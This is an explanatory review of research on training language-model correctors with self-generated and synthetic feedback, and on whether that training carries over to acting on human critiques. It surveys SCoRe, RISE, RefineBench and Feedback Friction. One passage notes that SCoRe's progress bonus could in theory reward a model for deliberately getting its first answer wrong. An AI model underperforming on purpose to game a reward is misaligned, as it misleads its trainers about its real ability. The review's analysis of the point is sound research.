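# Do language models trained on self-generated feedback learn to act on human critiques?

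## What is a trained corrector, and who writes its feedback?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, often produce answers that are nearly right, such as a program with one wrong line or a summary that leaves out a name. Starting again wastes the good part of such an answer, so researchers have trained models specifically to revise. These models, called correctors, take a task, a flawed first answer and usually a written comment on what is wrong, and produce a revised answer. People could write the comments, but other language models or the corrector itself usually do, because human comments are expensive. Practice on machine-written comments may well make a model better at revising. Whether it also makes the model better at acting on human comments is a different question, and the two are easy to confuse.

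The draft is the model's first answer. A critique is a written statement of what is wrong with a draft, sometimes with advice on how to fix it. Feedback includes critiques, but also things that are not critiques, such as a failed test, a compiler's error message or the bare verdict "wrong".

Write $x$ for the task, $y_0$ for the draft, $f$ for the critique and $y$ for the revision. A language model assigns a probability to every possible text that could follow its input, so a corrector is a probability distribution over revisions,

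$$p_\theta(y \mid x, y_0, f),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Welleck, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, separated the corrector from the generator, the model that writes the draft. The output of the two together is then

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{y_0} p_0(y_0 \mid x)\, p_\theta(y \mid x, y_0, f(y_0)),$$

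with the sum running over all the drafts that the generator $p_0$ might write. Generator and corrector can be one model or two very unequal ones: a corrector of theirs with 1.3 billion parameters revised the output of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. In most of their experiments $f$ was empty and the corrector had only the task and the draft to go on. Revision with no outside feedback is self-revision, and it remains self-revision if the model first writes itself a critique. When the critique comes from outside, the job is guided revision.

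An example from *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) shows the parts. The task asks for a Python function that adds up the three lowest positive numbers in a list. The draft sorts the list and adds up the first three entries. Given −5, 0, 2, 4, 7 and 10, it returns −3 instead of 13. The draft passes the one worked example in the task description because that list holds only positive numbers, so the bug shows up only in tests that the description leaves out. A paid annotator wrote that the code "finds the sum of the smallest 3 numbers, not the smallest 3 positive numbers", and added that it has to ignore zero and negatives. The corrected code adds one line before the sort to remove them.

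### Two ways to train it

Supervised fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. For a corrector, the input is $x$, $y_0$ and $f$, and the desired output is a good revision $y^*$. The training program computes the loss $-\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, y_0, f)$, which is large when the model gives $y^*$ a low probability, and adjusts $\theta$ slightly to reduce it. After many such steps, the model's revisions resemble the targets more closely. Chen and colleagues trained their corrector this way on 44 tasks, with the human critique in the input and the annotator's own repair as the target. Targets need not come from people. Welleck and colleagues sampled many answers to each task, scored them automatically (for a program, by whether it produces the right result), and paired worse answers with better ones. They trained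 more often on pairs with a large gain in score and similar texts, which trains the corrector to edit a draft rather than replace it.

Reinforcement learning trains the corrector without a target. The corrector writes a revision, a scoring program gives it a numerical reward $R$, and the update makes high-reward revisions more likely, which raises the average of $R(x, y)$ over the corrector's own revisions. For the summing function, the reward could be 1 if the revision passes every test and 0 otherwise. Two recent papers, *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) and *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026), set up training as a conversation between a student, which is the corrector, and a teacher, a model that comments on the student's attempts. Both use sparse rewards, which means the student is rewarded for outcomes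 such as a correct final answer, with no separate reward for intermediate turns. In the first paper, the teacher comments only on answers that have failed, so a comment is evidence of an error regardless of its content.

Neither method checks whether the corrector used the critique $f$. If a model can work out the repair from the task and the draft alone, it can lower the loss or raise the reward just as well while ignoring the critique.

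### Who writes the critique

The cheapest source of feedback is the model itself. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses one model to write a draft, critique it and revise it, with a different prompt for each step and no training. Such critiques can also be used as training data, which makes them self-generated feedback. The critic has no information that the corrector lacks, because both have the same task, draft and parameters. A self-critique may still catch a fault that the first pass missed, but it cannot add outside information.

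A stronger model might notice the missing condition in the summing function that the corrector's own model would miss. If it works from only the task and the draft, however, it adds only skill. Chen and colleagues used OpenAI's InstructGPT in place of their annotators and compared the results with those from human feedback.

A simulated teacher is a model with something in its input that the corrector cannot see. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, this can be the correct solution or the output of private tests. *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* formalizes the same arrangement, in which the teacher's reply depends on the conversation so far and on private knowledge $k_t$, while the student sees only the conversation. *ConvCodeWorld* (Han, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), a test environment for models that write code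 over several turns, has GPT-4o play both an expert, who compares the draft with a correct reference program, and a novice, who has no reference. The novice mostly puts compiler messages and test results into words. The corrector receives those same messages and results, so the novice hardly counts as a teacher under this definition.

A model that sees the correct answer when writing feedback may give it away. Welleck and colleagues let the model that wrote their feedback on mathematics problems see the correct solution, even at test time. They acknowledged that the solution might leak through the feedback and treated the result only as a feasibility check.

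Templates are fixed sentences with gaps that a program fills in. Welleck and colleagues used them to produce feedback such as "adding constraint word: read" for a task in which a sentence must contain certain words. During training, the program found the missing word by comparing the draft with the better answer used as the target. *Learning to Simulate Natural Language Feedback for Interactive Semantic Parsing* (Yan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) covers systems that turn plain English questions into database queries, and one of its templates names the correct column and the wrong one it should replace. A program can fill in such templates without understanding language, but it must have the right answer. That gives it the exact difference between draft and answer, which is more information than most human critics have.

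What paid annotators know depends on what the researchers show them. Chen and colleagues showed their annotators the task, its unit tests and up to ten failing programs. The annotators picked a program that looked easy to fix and wrote one to four sentences on what was wrong and how to correct it, without giving whole lines of code. The corrector saw only one of the tests, which was part of the task description, so the annotators had private information, much as a simulated teacher does.

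In *Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Hassan Awadallah, 2020), by contrast, the feedback came from ten crowd workers who did not know SQL, the language of database queries. They saw a question, a step-by-step account in plain English of what the system's query did, and an overview of the tables in the database, but not the correct query. They first judged whether the system's query answered the question and, if it did not, wrote a correction. They could evidently follow what they saw, since they recognised correct queries as correct 96.4% of the time.

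Those crowd workers stood in for the last kind of author, the ordinary user. Yan and colleagues assume that users cannot read the query, since anyone who could would not need the system. Users do know what they wanted. One question in the dataset of Elgohary and colleagues asks for all the locations whose names contain the word "film", and the system's query returned addresses. The correction reads "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations". The question didn't specify whether to return names or addresses, so this critique adds information that the system could not have found by rereading it. In the summing example, the word "positive" was in the task from the start, and the annotator's sentence only directs attention to it.

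Synthetic feedback comes from the model itself, a stronger model, a simulated teacher or a template, while human-written feedback comes from annotators and users. Either kind of critic may have the answer or lack it. Simulated teachers have the answer or test results, as did the annotators in Chen and colleagues' study. A model criticising its own draft does not have the answer, and neither did the crowd workers who worked with database queries. An experiment that compares human critiques with synthetic ones can therefore vary both the kind of author and the author's information.

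Self-critiques and template critiques also differ in wording. For the summing function, a vague self-critique might read, "The function may not handle all inputs correctly. Consider edge cases." A template might produce, "Use the positive numbers in the list in place of all numbers in the list." (Both examples are made up.) The vague critique fits almost any program, so a corrector that acts on it has to find the bug itself. The template critique is exact, but every critique from that template has the same wording apart from the filled-in gaps. A corrector could learn to copy the contents of the gaps without learning much about how people phrase criticism. Self-critiques can also be specific. Madaan and colleagues prompted their models for specific ones, and contrast "Avoid repeated calculations in the for loop" with the generic "Improve the efficiency of the code".

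A corrector trained on either sort of feedback faces a distribution shift when it receives the annotator's sentence, meaning that its input differs from its training data.

### What a critique costs

Chen and colleagues paid annotators an average of $23 to critique and repair each program, which took an average of 27 minutes. A tenth of the programs took 43 minutes or more, even though annotators were told to choose drafts that looked easy to fix. Although the programs were short beginner-level exercises, the 195 in the final dataset cost nearly $4,500 at that average price.

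Database corrections are quicker to write. Yan and colleagues call human annotation "prohibitively expensive" and cite a figure of 6 minutes per annotation from Elgohary and colleagues, whose workers wrote at most 15 tokens (words or pieces of words) each time. At that rate, the 5,409 items in the original collection took about 540 hours.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that simulated feedback costs about 1.5% as much as human feedback. Their most expensive run needed 15,905 turns of feedback and cost $215 in GPT-4o fees, and they estimate that people would have cost about $14,792. That estimate assumes 96 seconds of work per turn, a figure from an earlier study, at the average American private-sector wage of $35.04 an hour, so each human critique would cost less than a dollar. This price isn't directly comparable to that of the $23 programs, which included a repair, but 96 seconds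 seems short for a careful reading of somebody else's code, so the saving over good human work may be larger than Han and colleagues estimate.

Price is only part of the explanation. In student-and-teacher reinforcement learning, the corrector keeps producing new attempts, and each failed one needs its own comment. Researchers cannot collect those comments beforehand, so a human teacher would have to be available throughout training. Yan and colleagues point out that even with a fixed dataset, critiques of one system's mistakes may generalise poorly to another's, so a new model can require a new round of annotation.

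### The question, stated exactly

To measure the effect of training on synthetic feedback, we can compare how often a model repairs a flawed draft before and after training, under three conditions. The success rate is $A_{\varnothing}$ with no outside critique (self-revision), $A_{\text{syn}}$ with synthetic critiques, and $A_{\text{hum}}$ with human-written critiques. Training may raise any of them. For example, a trained model might now add the missing condition to the summing function unaided, when given the template sentence, or when given the annotator's sentence. Transfer is a rise in $A_{\text{hum}}$ caused by training on synthetic feedback. Even a large rise in $A_{\varnothing}$ or $A_{\text{syn}}$ is not transfer, although only these two can be measured without hiring people to write critiques.

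Even a rise in $A_{\text{hum}}$ does not by itself show that a model acts on human critiques, because a model that has become better at finding bugs unaided will also repair more drafts when given a critique, whether or not it uses the critique. The relevant measure is uptake, the degree to which the revision makes the change that the critique asked for. Passing the tests does not establish uptake, as Chen and colleagues note, because a program can pass after the model has discarded the draft and written something else. They therefore used a shuffled-feedback control, in which the corrector receives a critique of a different draft. If the corrector repairs just as many programs with the shuffled critiques, it was not using the original ones.

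## Is revising one's own work the same ability as acting on someone else's critique?

Revising one's own work and acting on someone else's critique can be very different abilities in ordinary chat models, which have no special training as correctors. If they were the same ability, there would be little reason to doubt that training on self-generated feedback transfers to human critiques.

### Revising with and without a checklist

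*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 such models in both conditions. The benchmark has 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including mathematics problems, essay questions from the California bar exam and humanities essays from South Korean universities. Each problem comes with a checklist of, on average, ten yes-or-no questions about what a good answer should contain. Some checklists came from the institutions that set the problems. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them by hand.

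A model answers the problem and then has four chances to revise, for five turns in total. After each turn, GPT-4.1 checks the answer against the checklist, and the answer passes only if it satisfies every item. In self-revision, the model may stop whenever it considers the answer finished. In guided revision, each new request lists the items that the previous answer failed. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

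| Model | First answer | After revising alone | After revising with failed items listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 8.6 | 88.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

When the 34 models revised their work without guidance, their scores changed by only −2.5 to +2.6 points over five turns. When they were shown the items they had failed, most of the larger models ended up passing most of the problems. The order of the models also changed. GPT-5 was second best without guidance, but with guidance it finished below Qwen2.5-72B, which passed fewer than a tenth of the problems on its own. DeepSeek-R1's score fell slightly without guidance and rose 83 points with it, a larger gain than all but one of the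 other models made. If both tasks relied on a single ability, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each. Strong models do tend to lead in both conditions, but these exceptions are large.

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so Lee and colleagues could see what it did when revising alone. Its reasoning shrank by about 70% after the first turn, and by the third turn the model was mostly confirming that its previous answer was consistent. Between the second and third turns, 19.1% of the graded results went from right to wrong and only 8.1% from wrong to right. Self-revision worked better in some fields. For example, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law problems without help.

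To find out why self-revision fails so often, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist without marking the items they had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's final score was 75.8 instead of 31.3, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 48.2 instead of 4.6. Listing only the failed items, as in the table, raised each score by about another 20 points. In another experiment, models received half of the checklist and had to work out the rest themselves. They addressed the items they received but made little progress on the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that some models can refine an answer but cannot identify what needs fixing.

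That conclusion needs a qualification, because a checklist written from a reference answer can contain parts of the answer. For example, a checklist for a law problem might include the item "Does the answer point out that the buyer never signed?" A model that would never have thought of the signature can still pass this item after reading it. The score therefore reflects both skill at revising and information from the checklist that the model did not have.

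### How much of the gap is information?

In some settings, most of the gap comes from information that the outside critic has and the model lacks. In *When Benchmarks Talk*, Pan, Shar and colleagues (2025) cut the description of each programming problem down to a sentence. One problem is to calculate how long an airline passenger waits for lunch while two flight attendants serve the plane. The full description gives the serving speed and the order of rows and seats, and the short version leaves out much of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet played a user who could see the full description and a correct solution, and it commented on the attempts of ten other models or copies of itself for up to five rounds. For comparison, the same models critiqued their own programs for five rounds with only the short description.

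On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, the models passed 3.4% of the tests after self-critique. They passed 38.1% when the simulated user gave a paragraph of feedback in each round, and 42.8% when the feedback suggested changes to the code. In a single attempt at the full description, without feedback, they passed 33.5%. Self-critique could not reveal details missing from the request, such as the order of the seats, so most of this difference is weak evidence about skill. The setup does resemble ordinary use, in which people leave details out of a request and add them later.

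Outside feedback was not always better than self-critique. On LiveCodeBench, a set of more recent problems, the models scored 18.3% with a simulated user who only rephrased the request and 27.4% with self-critique. Pan and colleagues also checked whether each comment judged the program's correctness accurately. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved its programs as often after sentence and paragraph feedback that misjudged them as after feedback that judged them accurately. A comment can misjudge the program and still contain a useful suggestion, but some of the gain may come from having another attempt. A shuffled-feedback control would help separate these two explanations.

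### Planted errors and real complaints

A fairer comparison uses errors that a careful reader could find without being told anything new. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) deliberately introduced such errors into answers by OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions, mostly on programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash spoiled each answer in four ways: swapping a cause with its effect, dropping an essential detail, replacing a name or number, and reversing a condition. In one example, a database command that should delete inactive accounts loses its last few words and deletes every account. Annotators checked 64 of the spoiled answers and agreed that 92% of them were wrong.

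For each error, Gemini 3 Flash also wrote three comments in the style of a hurried user. One gave the fix ("You forgot to import json"), one only described the problem ("Seems like a step is missing"), and one gave only a verdict ("Incomplete"). Two models then revised the answers with and without a comment, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether the error was gone.

Gemini 3 Flash removed 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% when the comment gave the fix. For Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, the corresponding figures are 42.7% and 77.9% in the paper's text but 49.2% and 80.8% in its tables, a gain of about 35 or 32 points. Comments that only described the problem added about 6 points for the large model and 17 for the small one, and comments that gave only a verdict added about 3 and 10.

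For the large model, the gap between the two abilities is about 9 points, compared with more than 60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on RefineBench. This is partly because the planted errors are easier to find than whatever is missing from a bar exam essay. It may also be because the models were not revising their own work. A model may notice someone else's slip more easily than a mistake that comes from its own misunderstanding, and Gemini 3 Flash had itself planted the errors it then had to find. The 86.3% therefore probably overestimates how well it would do on its own unintended mistakes.

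Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 cases from real conversations between people and chatbots. One language model picked out the users' complaints, and another kept only those that would improve the answer for anyone who asked the same question. This filter removed about half of the complaints, including ones like a user asking for a pasta recipe and later mentioning that it should be vegan. The filter makes sense for training a general model, but it also removes many of the critiques that contain information only the user has, so the benefit of real complaints may be larger than the study suggests.

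On the remaining complaints, the rate at which revisions resolved the issue rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B. These are the only figures here from ordinary users' own words, but they are also the least reliable. When people checked a sample of the judge's decisions, their agreement with it had a Cohen's kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted errors (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The right fix for a planted error is known, but when a user writes "that is incorrect", the judge has to guess what a good revision would be. Random mistakes by the judge would tend to hide a difference between the conditions, but the judge would exaggerate the difference if it gave credit for visibly responding to the complaint.

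A second way of judging gave the opposite result. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions side by side without seeing the complaint, and on the real conversations it more often preferred the revision made without feedback. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, it chose the one made without feedback 55.4% of the time and the one made with feedback 32.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. Don-Yehiya and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the revision with feedback had resolved the issue and the other had not. The judge should always have preferred the resolved answer, but it did so in 34% of these cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The weak agreement with people affects these two figures as well, because the cases were chosen using the same unreliable judgments. On the planted errors, where the selection is much more trustworthy, the judge preferred the resolved answer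 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one.

When the original answer and the spoiled one differed only in a planted error, the judge chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. But a revision changes many things at once, and revisions made without feedback contained a larger share of style changes, which seem to have swayed the judge. The judge also had to find the remaining error by itself. To test whether this mattered, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. Gemini chose correctly in 87.7% of cases where it had been able to remove the error unaided, and in 72.2% of cases where it had needed the feedback. An experiment on correctors that relies on this kind of judge could miss a real benefit from critiques.

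### Where guided revision levels off

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that guided revision does not reliably succeed, even when the critic knows the right answer and the corrector has many attempts. In the experiments, a model that answers a question wrongly receives feedback and tries again, up to ten times. It can see all its earlier attempts and the comments on them. The nine tasks cover competition mathematics, trivia, multiple-choice exams, five-digit multiplication and an unfamiliar base-16 version of that multiplication.

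The feedback came at three levels. At the first, the model was told only that its answer was wrong. At the second, the model commented on its own attempt after seeing the right answer and, for some tasks, a worked solution. Jiang and colleagues call this self-generated reflection, but the model was acting as a simulated teacher because it had seen the answer. At the third level, a stronger model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the comment from the same information. A program masked the final answer wherever a comment gave it away.

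Better feedback improved accuracy. With comments from the stronger model, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, about 27 points more than with the verdict alone. But accuracy typically rose for two to four rounds and then flattened out. It stayed below the target accuracy, Jiang and colleagues' term for the level a model would reach if it fully used the feedback it received. The best models remained 15–25% below that target on AIME and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. No model exceeded 20% on base-16 multiplication.

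A GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected choice would be right by the fourth attempt at the latest. Jiang and colleagues observed that models often went back to the same one or two options instead. This is poor guided revision, since even a bare verdict of "wrong" rules out the last answer.

Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that Claude 3.7 still got wrong after ten rounds. Depending on the task and the version of Claude, it attributed between 63% and 100% of them to "feedback resistance", meaning that the feedback was clear and accurate but the model did not act on it. People agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The label may still cover both a failure to use feedback and a lack of knowledge. In one example, Llama 4 Scout answers that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution. The feedback hints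 that this is wrong and advises the model to "pinpoint which crop was actually the catalyst", but does not name the crop. The model answers wheat again. It should have dropped wheat, but it could not have supplied the right crop if it lacked that knowledge. Since the critics were not allowed to reveal answers, some of the remaining errors must come from missing knowledge.

This also helps explain why guided revision looks so much better on RefineBench. A checklist item can include the content missing from the answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues deliberately left the last step to the model.

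They tested several explanations for the plateau. Improvement was not consistently related to how familiar the subject was, as measured by Wikipedia traffic for the people and things in a question. It was also not consistently related to the difficulty of the reasoning, which they tested by comparing five-digit with six-digit multiplication. The models did not fail on the same questions either. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of three Llama models failed, all three failed only 7%. Making the sampling more random helped little. Discarding answers that the model had already tried raised accuracy, but not to the target.

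The evidence on confidence changed between versions of *Feedback Friction*. In June 2025, Jiang and colleagues measured confidence by the average probability the model gave to the words of its first answer, found no clear link with later improvement, and ruled out overconfidence as a cause. The NeurIPS conference version uses semantic entropy, which is low when a model's repeated answers to one question agree in meaning, and reports that confident answers are harder to correct. Semantic entropy seems better suited to the question, since a model can be unsure of its wording but settled on its answer. If the revised finding holds, a critique is least effective on the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are also the ones it is unlikely to catch by itself.

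### Finding an error and repairing it

To revise its own work, a model must find an error and then repair it. A good critique already identifies the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) measured the two abilities separately. Models of the time were poor at finding even unambiguous mistakes in a chain of reasoning. When Tyen and colleagues gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it go back to that point, its results improved on all five reasoning tasks.

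*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models had trouble locating the error in a student's solution even when they were given a correct reference solution. Missing information is therefore not the only reason that models find it hard to locate mistakes.

In an early experiment, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's own critiques with human ones in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*. GPT-4 had written 40 programs that failed their tests. Sixteen programmers wrote a total of two comments on each program, and GPT-4 wrote two of its own. GPT-4 then attempted 25 repairs for each comment. The repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with GPT-4's comments and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On the hardest problems, the rates were 3.7% and 14.7%. Only 2 of the 80 human comments contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was not simply copying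 a solution.

The main difference seems to be that the programmers were right more often. Olausson and colleagues found 32 of GPT-4's 80 comments obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the programmers' 80. If only accurate comments lead to successful repairs, GPT-4 succeeded in about 56% of its attempts with an accurate comment of its own and about 58% with an accurate human one. On this rough calculation, GPT-4 used accurate critiques from people about as well as its own, and nearly the whole gap arose because the programmers were better at finding the fault. The sample is small, and Olausson and colleagues judged accuracy at a glance. But the result fits their other experiments, in which GPT-3.5 also repaired more programs when GPT-4 wrote the critiques, so the improvement did not depend on a human author.

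The distinction can be written down simply. Let $q$ be the chance that a model finds an error unaided, $u$ the chance that a human critique leads it to the error, and $r$ the chance that it repairs an error it has located. If repair is equally hard either way, then the success rates without feedback and with human critiques are roughly

$$A_{\varnothing} \approx q\,r, \qquad A_{\text{hum}} \approx u\,r.$$

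Training can raise any of the three. A corrector that learns to check every program for negative numbers has a higher $q$. It will repair more drafts alone, but it gains nothing when an annotator has already pointed out the negative numbers. A corrector that gets better at rewriting faulty code has a higher $r$ and improves with or without a critique. One that gets better at connecting a person's words with the right line of the draft has a higher $u$, which $A_{\varnothing}$ does not measure. When critiques are vague, $u$ depends largely on $q$, because a user who writes only "Incomplete" leaves the model to find the fault.

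## What can a corrector learn from feedback it wrote itself?

Whether training improves a corrector's skill at finding errors unaided ($q$), following a person's critique to them ($u$) or repairing them ($r$) depends on what the training rewards. The best-known methods for training models on their own output reward different things, and some never give the corrector a critique that varies from draft to draft.

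### A stronger model's critiques, then the model's own

Self-Refinement Tuning, which Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Teaching Language Models to Self-Improve by Learning from Language Feedback*, starts with critiques from a stronger model. Tulu2-7B, a small open chat model, answered 25,000 instructions. For each answer, GPT-4 Turbo listed the weaknesses, suggested improvements, gave a score from 1 to 10 and wrote a better version. Hu and colleagues discarded badly formatted examples and those in which the new version scored below the draft. They then fine-tuned Tulu2 models of three sizes on the remaining 22,000. Each training text runs from the instruction through the draft and critique to the revision, and the loss covers everything after the instruction:

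$$-\log p_\theta(y_0, f, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x) - \log p_\theta(f \mid x, y_0) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, y_0, f).$$

The model therefore learns to write the draft, criticise it as GPT-4 did, and revise it as GPT-4 did given the critique. The loss on the revision is the ordinary supervised loss for a corrector, so this stage could teach the model to use critiques.

The model uses self-generated feedback only after it has been fine-tuned. It drafts, critiques and revises answers to new instructions, then scores both versions. If the revision scores higher, the two versions become a training pair, and direct preference optimisation raises the probability of the revision relative to the draft. Because the pair does not include the critique, the model learns to write the revised answer straight away but gets no practice at acting on a critique.

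On AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 open-ended instructions, the share of answers that beat GPT-4 Turbo's rose from 9.6% to 25.8% for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. About two-thirds of that gain came by the end of the stage with GPT-4's critiques, when the share was 20.2%. At test time, the trained model critiqued and revised its own answer once, so the result measures self-revision. The result may also overstate the method's benefit, because GPT-4 Turbo both supplied training critiques and judged the answers. The model's answers had also become nearly three-quarters longer, which Hu and colleagues acknowledge could have influenced the result.

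They also tested the models as critics, by checking whether the scores they gave to 500 pairs of answers agreed with human preferences. After the self-feedback stage, agreement fell from 74.4% to 68.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 72.2% to 68.9% for the 13-billion one, and barely changed for the largest. With only 500 pairs, the 13-billion model's drop could be chance, but its answers improved over the same stage, so a model can get better at answering without getting better at criticism.

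### Retrying without a critique

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used no critiques in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, SCoRe, gives the model two attempts at a problem. After the first attempt, the model always receives the same instruction: there might be an error in the solution above, so correct it if there is one. A checker compares both attempts with the known answer during training, but there is no checker at test time.

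Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own revisions had not worked well. Before training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 11.2 points lower on its second attempt than on its first on MATH, a set of competition problems. Fine-tuning it on revisions that had turned a wrong answer into a right one made the drop slightly larger. Pairing wrong answers with right ones, as Welleck and colleagues did, turned the drop into a gain of 1.8 points. But the fine-tuned models often returned their first answer unchanged, which Kumar and colleagues call behaviour collapse. The model trained on pairs also showed distribution shift, even though no human was involved: it got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting the drafts it now wrote.

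Ordinary reinforcement learning collapsed too, because two strategies earn the same reward on the training problems. A model can learn to improve on its first attempt, or it can learn to make the first attempt as good as possible and then repeat it. SCoRe begins by rewarding only the second attempt, with a penalty that keeps first attempts close to those of the untrained model. It then trains both attempts together, with a bonus for progress. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the second attempt earns

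$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1).$$

Changing a wrong answer to a right one gets a reward of $1+\alpha$, changing a right answer to a wrong one gets $-\alpha$, and an answer that stays right or stays wrong gets its ordinary score. Kumar and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ above 1, so a wrong answer followed by a right one gets more total reward than two right answers. In theory, this gives the model an incentive to get its first answer wrong, but first attempts on MATH still improved.

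The headline gain of 15.6 points on MATH is the change in the accuracy difference between the two attempts, from −11.2 to +4.4, not a rise in accuracy itself. Nearly all of it came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of problems that went from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%, while the share that went from wrong to right rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%. There were fewer wrong answers left to repair, however, and the model repaired a larger proportion of them. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, most of the gain came from repairs, which rose from 7.9% to 15.2% of problems, while spoiled answers fell from 4.9% to 3.0%. The programming result is therefore much better evidence that the model learned to repair wrong answers. In both cases, the only feedback at test time was the fixed instruction.

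In *Recursive Introspection*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also use a fixed sentence, but theirs says that the answer is not correct and asks the model to think again. To collect training data for their method, RISE, they have the model attempt a problem, then supply a better answer as the target for its next turn. This answer is either written by a stronger model or chosen as the best of 16 further attempts by the model itself. Training gives more weight to targets with higher rewards. At test time, the model answers five times and receives the same sentence after each answer, whether it was right or wrong. A majority vote determines the final answer.

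Llama2-7B improved by 17.7 points over five turns on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when it was trained with a stronger model's answers as targets. Voting over five independent first answers gained 13.7 points, so revising in sequence added about 4 points more than sampling again. Llama-3-8B gained 8.2 points over five turns when trained with only its own answers as targets, but it had already gained 7.2 over five turns before any training, and five independent answers did better than five revisions. For Mistral-7B, Qu and colleagues report a self-trained gain of 6.6 points, but the two scores in their table differ by only 2.7, less than the untrained model's gain. They had the resources for only one round of self-training and expected that more would be needed.

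Qu and colleagues also ran a version in which a checker stopped the model at its first right answer, so the model was told "not correct" only when it was wrong. This is guided revision with a bare verdict, and is closer to what a dissatisfied user might type. Their scores imply that self-training raised the share of wrong first answers that Llama-3-8B eventually corrected from 29% to 45%, while the share for Mistral-7B stayed at about a fifth. But Llama had also become much better at solving the problems from scratch, so any extra attempt was more likely to succeed, whether or not the verdict helped.

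### Training the critique instead of the revision

Several later studies instead train the model to write better critiques. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) have a model attempt a task. If it fails, they tell it so and have it write a short reflection on what went wrong before it tries again. If the retry succeeds, training directly rewards only the words of the reflection, not those of either attempt. The tasks were function calling, in which the model picks a software tool and fills in its settings, and Countdown, in which it combines given numbers to reach a target.

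The table compares this method with SCoRe and with the self-trained version of RISE. It gives the percentage of right answers.

| Study, model and test | Before training: first answer | Before training: after revising | After training: first answer | After training: after revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH | 52.6 | 41.4 | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| Kumar and colleagues, Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval | 53.7 | 56.7 | 52.4 | 64.6 |
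| Qu and colleagues, Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 45.3 | 52.5 | 65.6 | 73.8 |
| Qu and colleagues, Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 33.7 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 39.5 |
| Bensal and colleagues, Qwen2-7B, function calling | 66.4 | 69.4 | 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Bensal and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 31.7 | 38.0 | 41.6 | 50.3 |

In every row except the two for SCoRe, training improved first answers more than it increased the gain from revising. SCoRe is also the only one of these methods whose reward includes the difference between attempts. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, much of the benefit seems to come from better first answers.

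This is surprising in the experiments of Bensal and colleagues, where only reflections earned rewards. They suggest that learning to reflect improves a model's reasoning in general. Self-revision improved too, especially on Countdown, where the average gain from reflecting rose from about 4.8 to 8.6 points across the six trained models. On function calling, it rose from about 3.5 to 4.7 points across the four trained models. Bensal and colleagues report a smaller rise on function calling, from 4.5 to 4.7, but the 4.5 seems to include larger models that they did not train. The only outside feedback in these tests was that the first attempt had failed.

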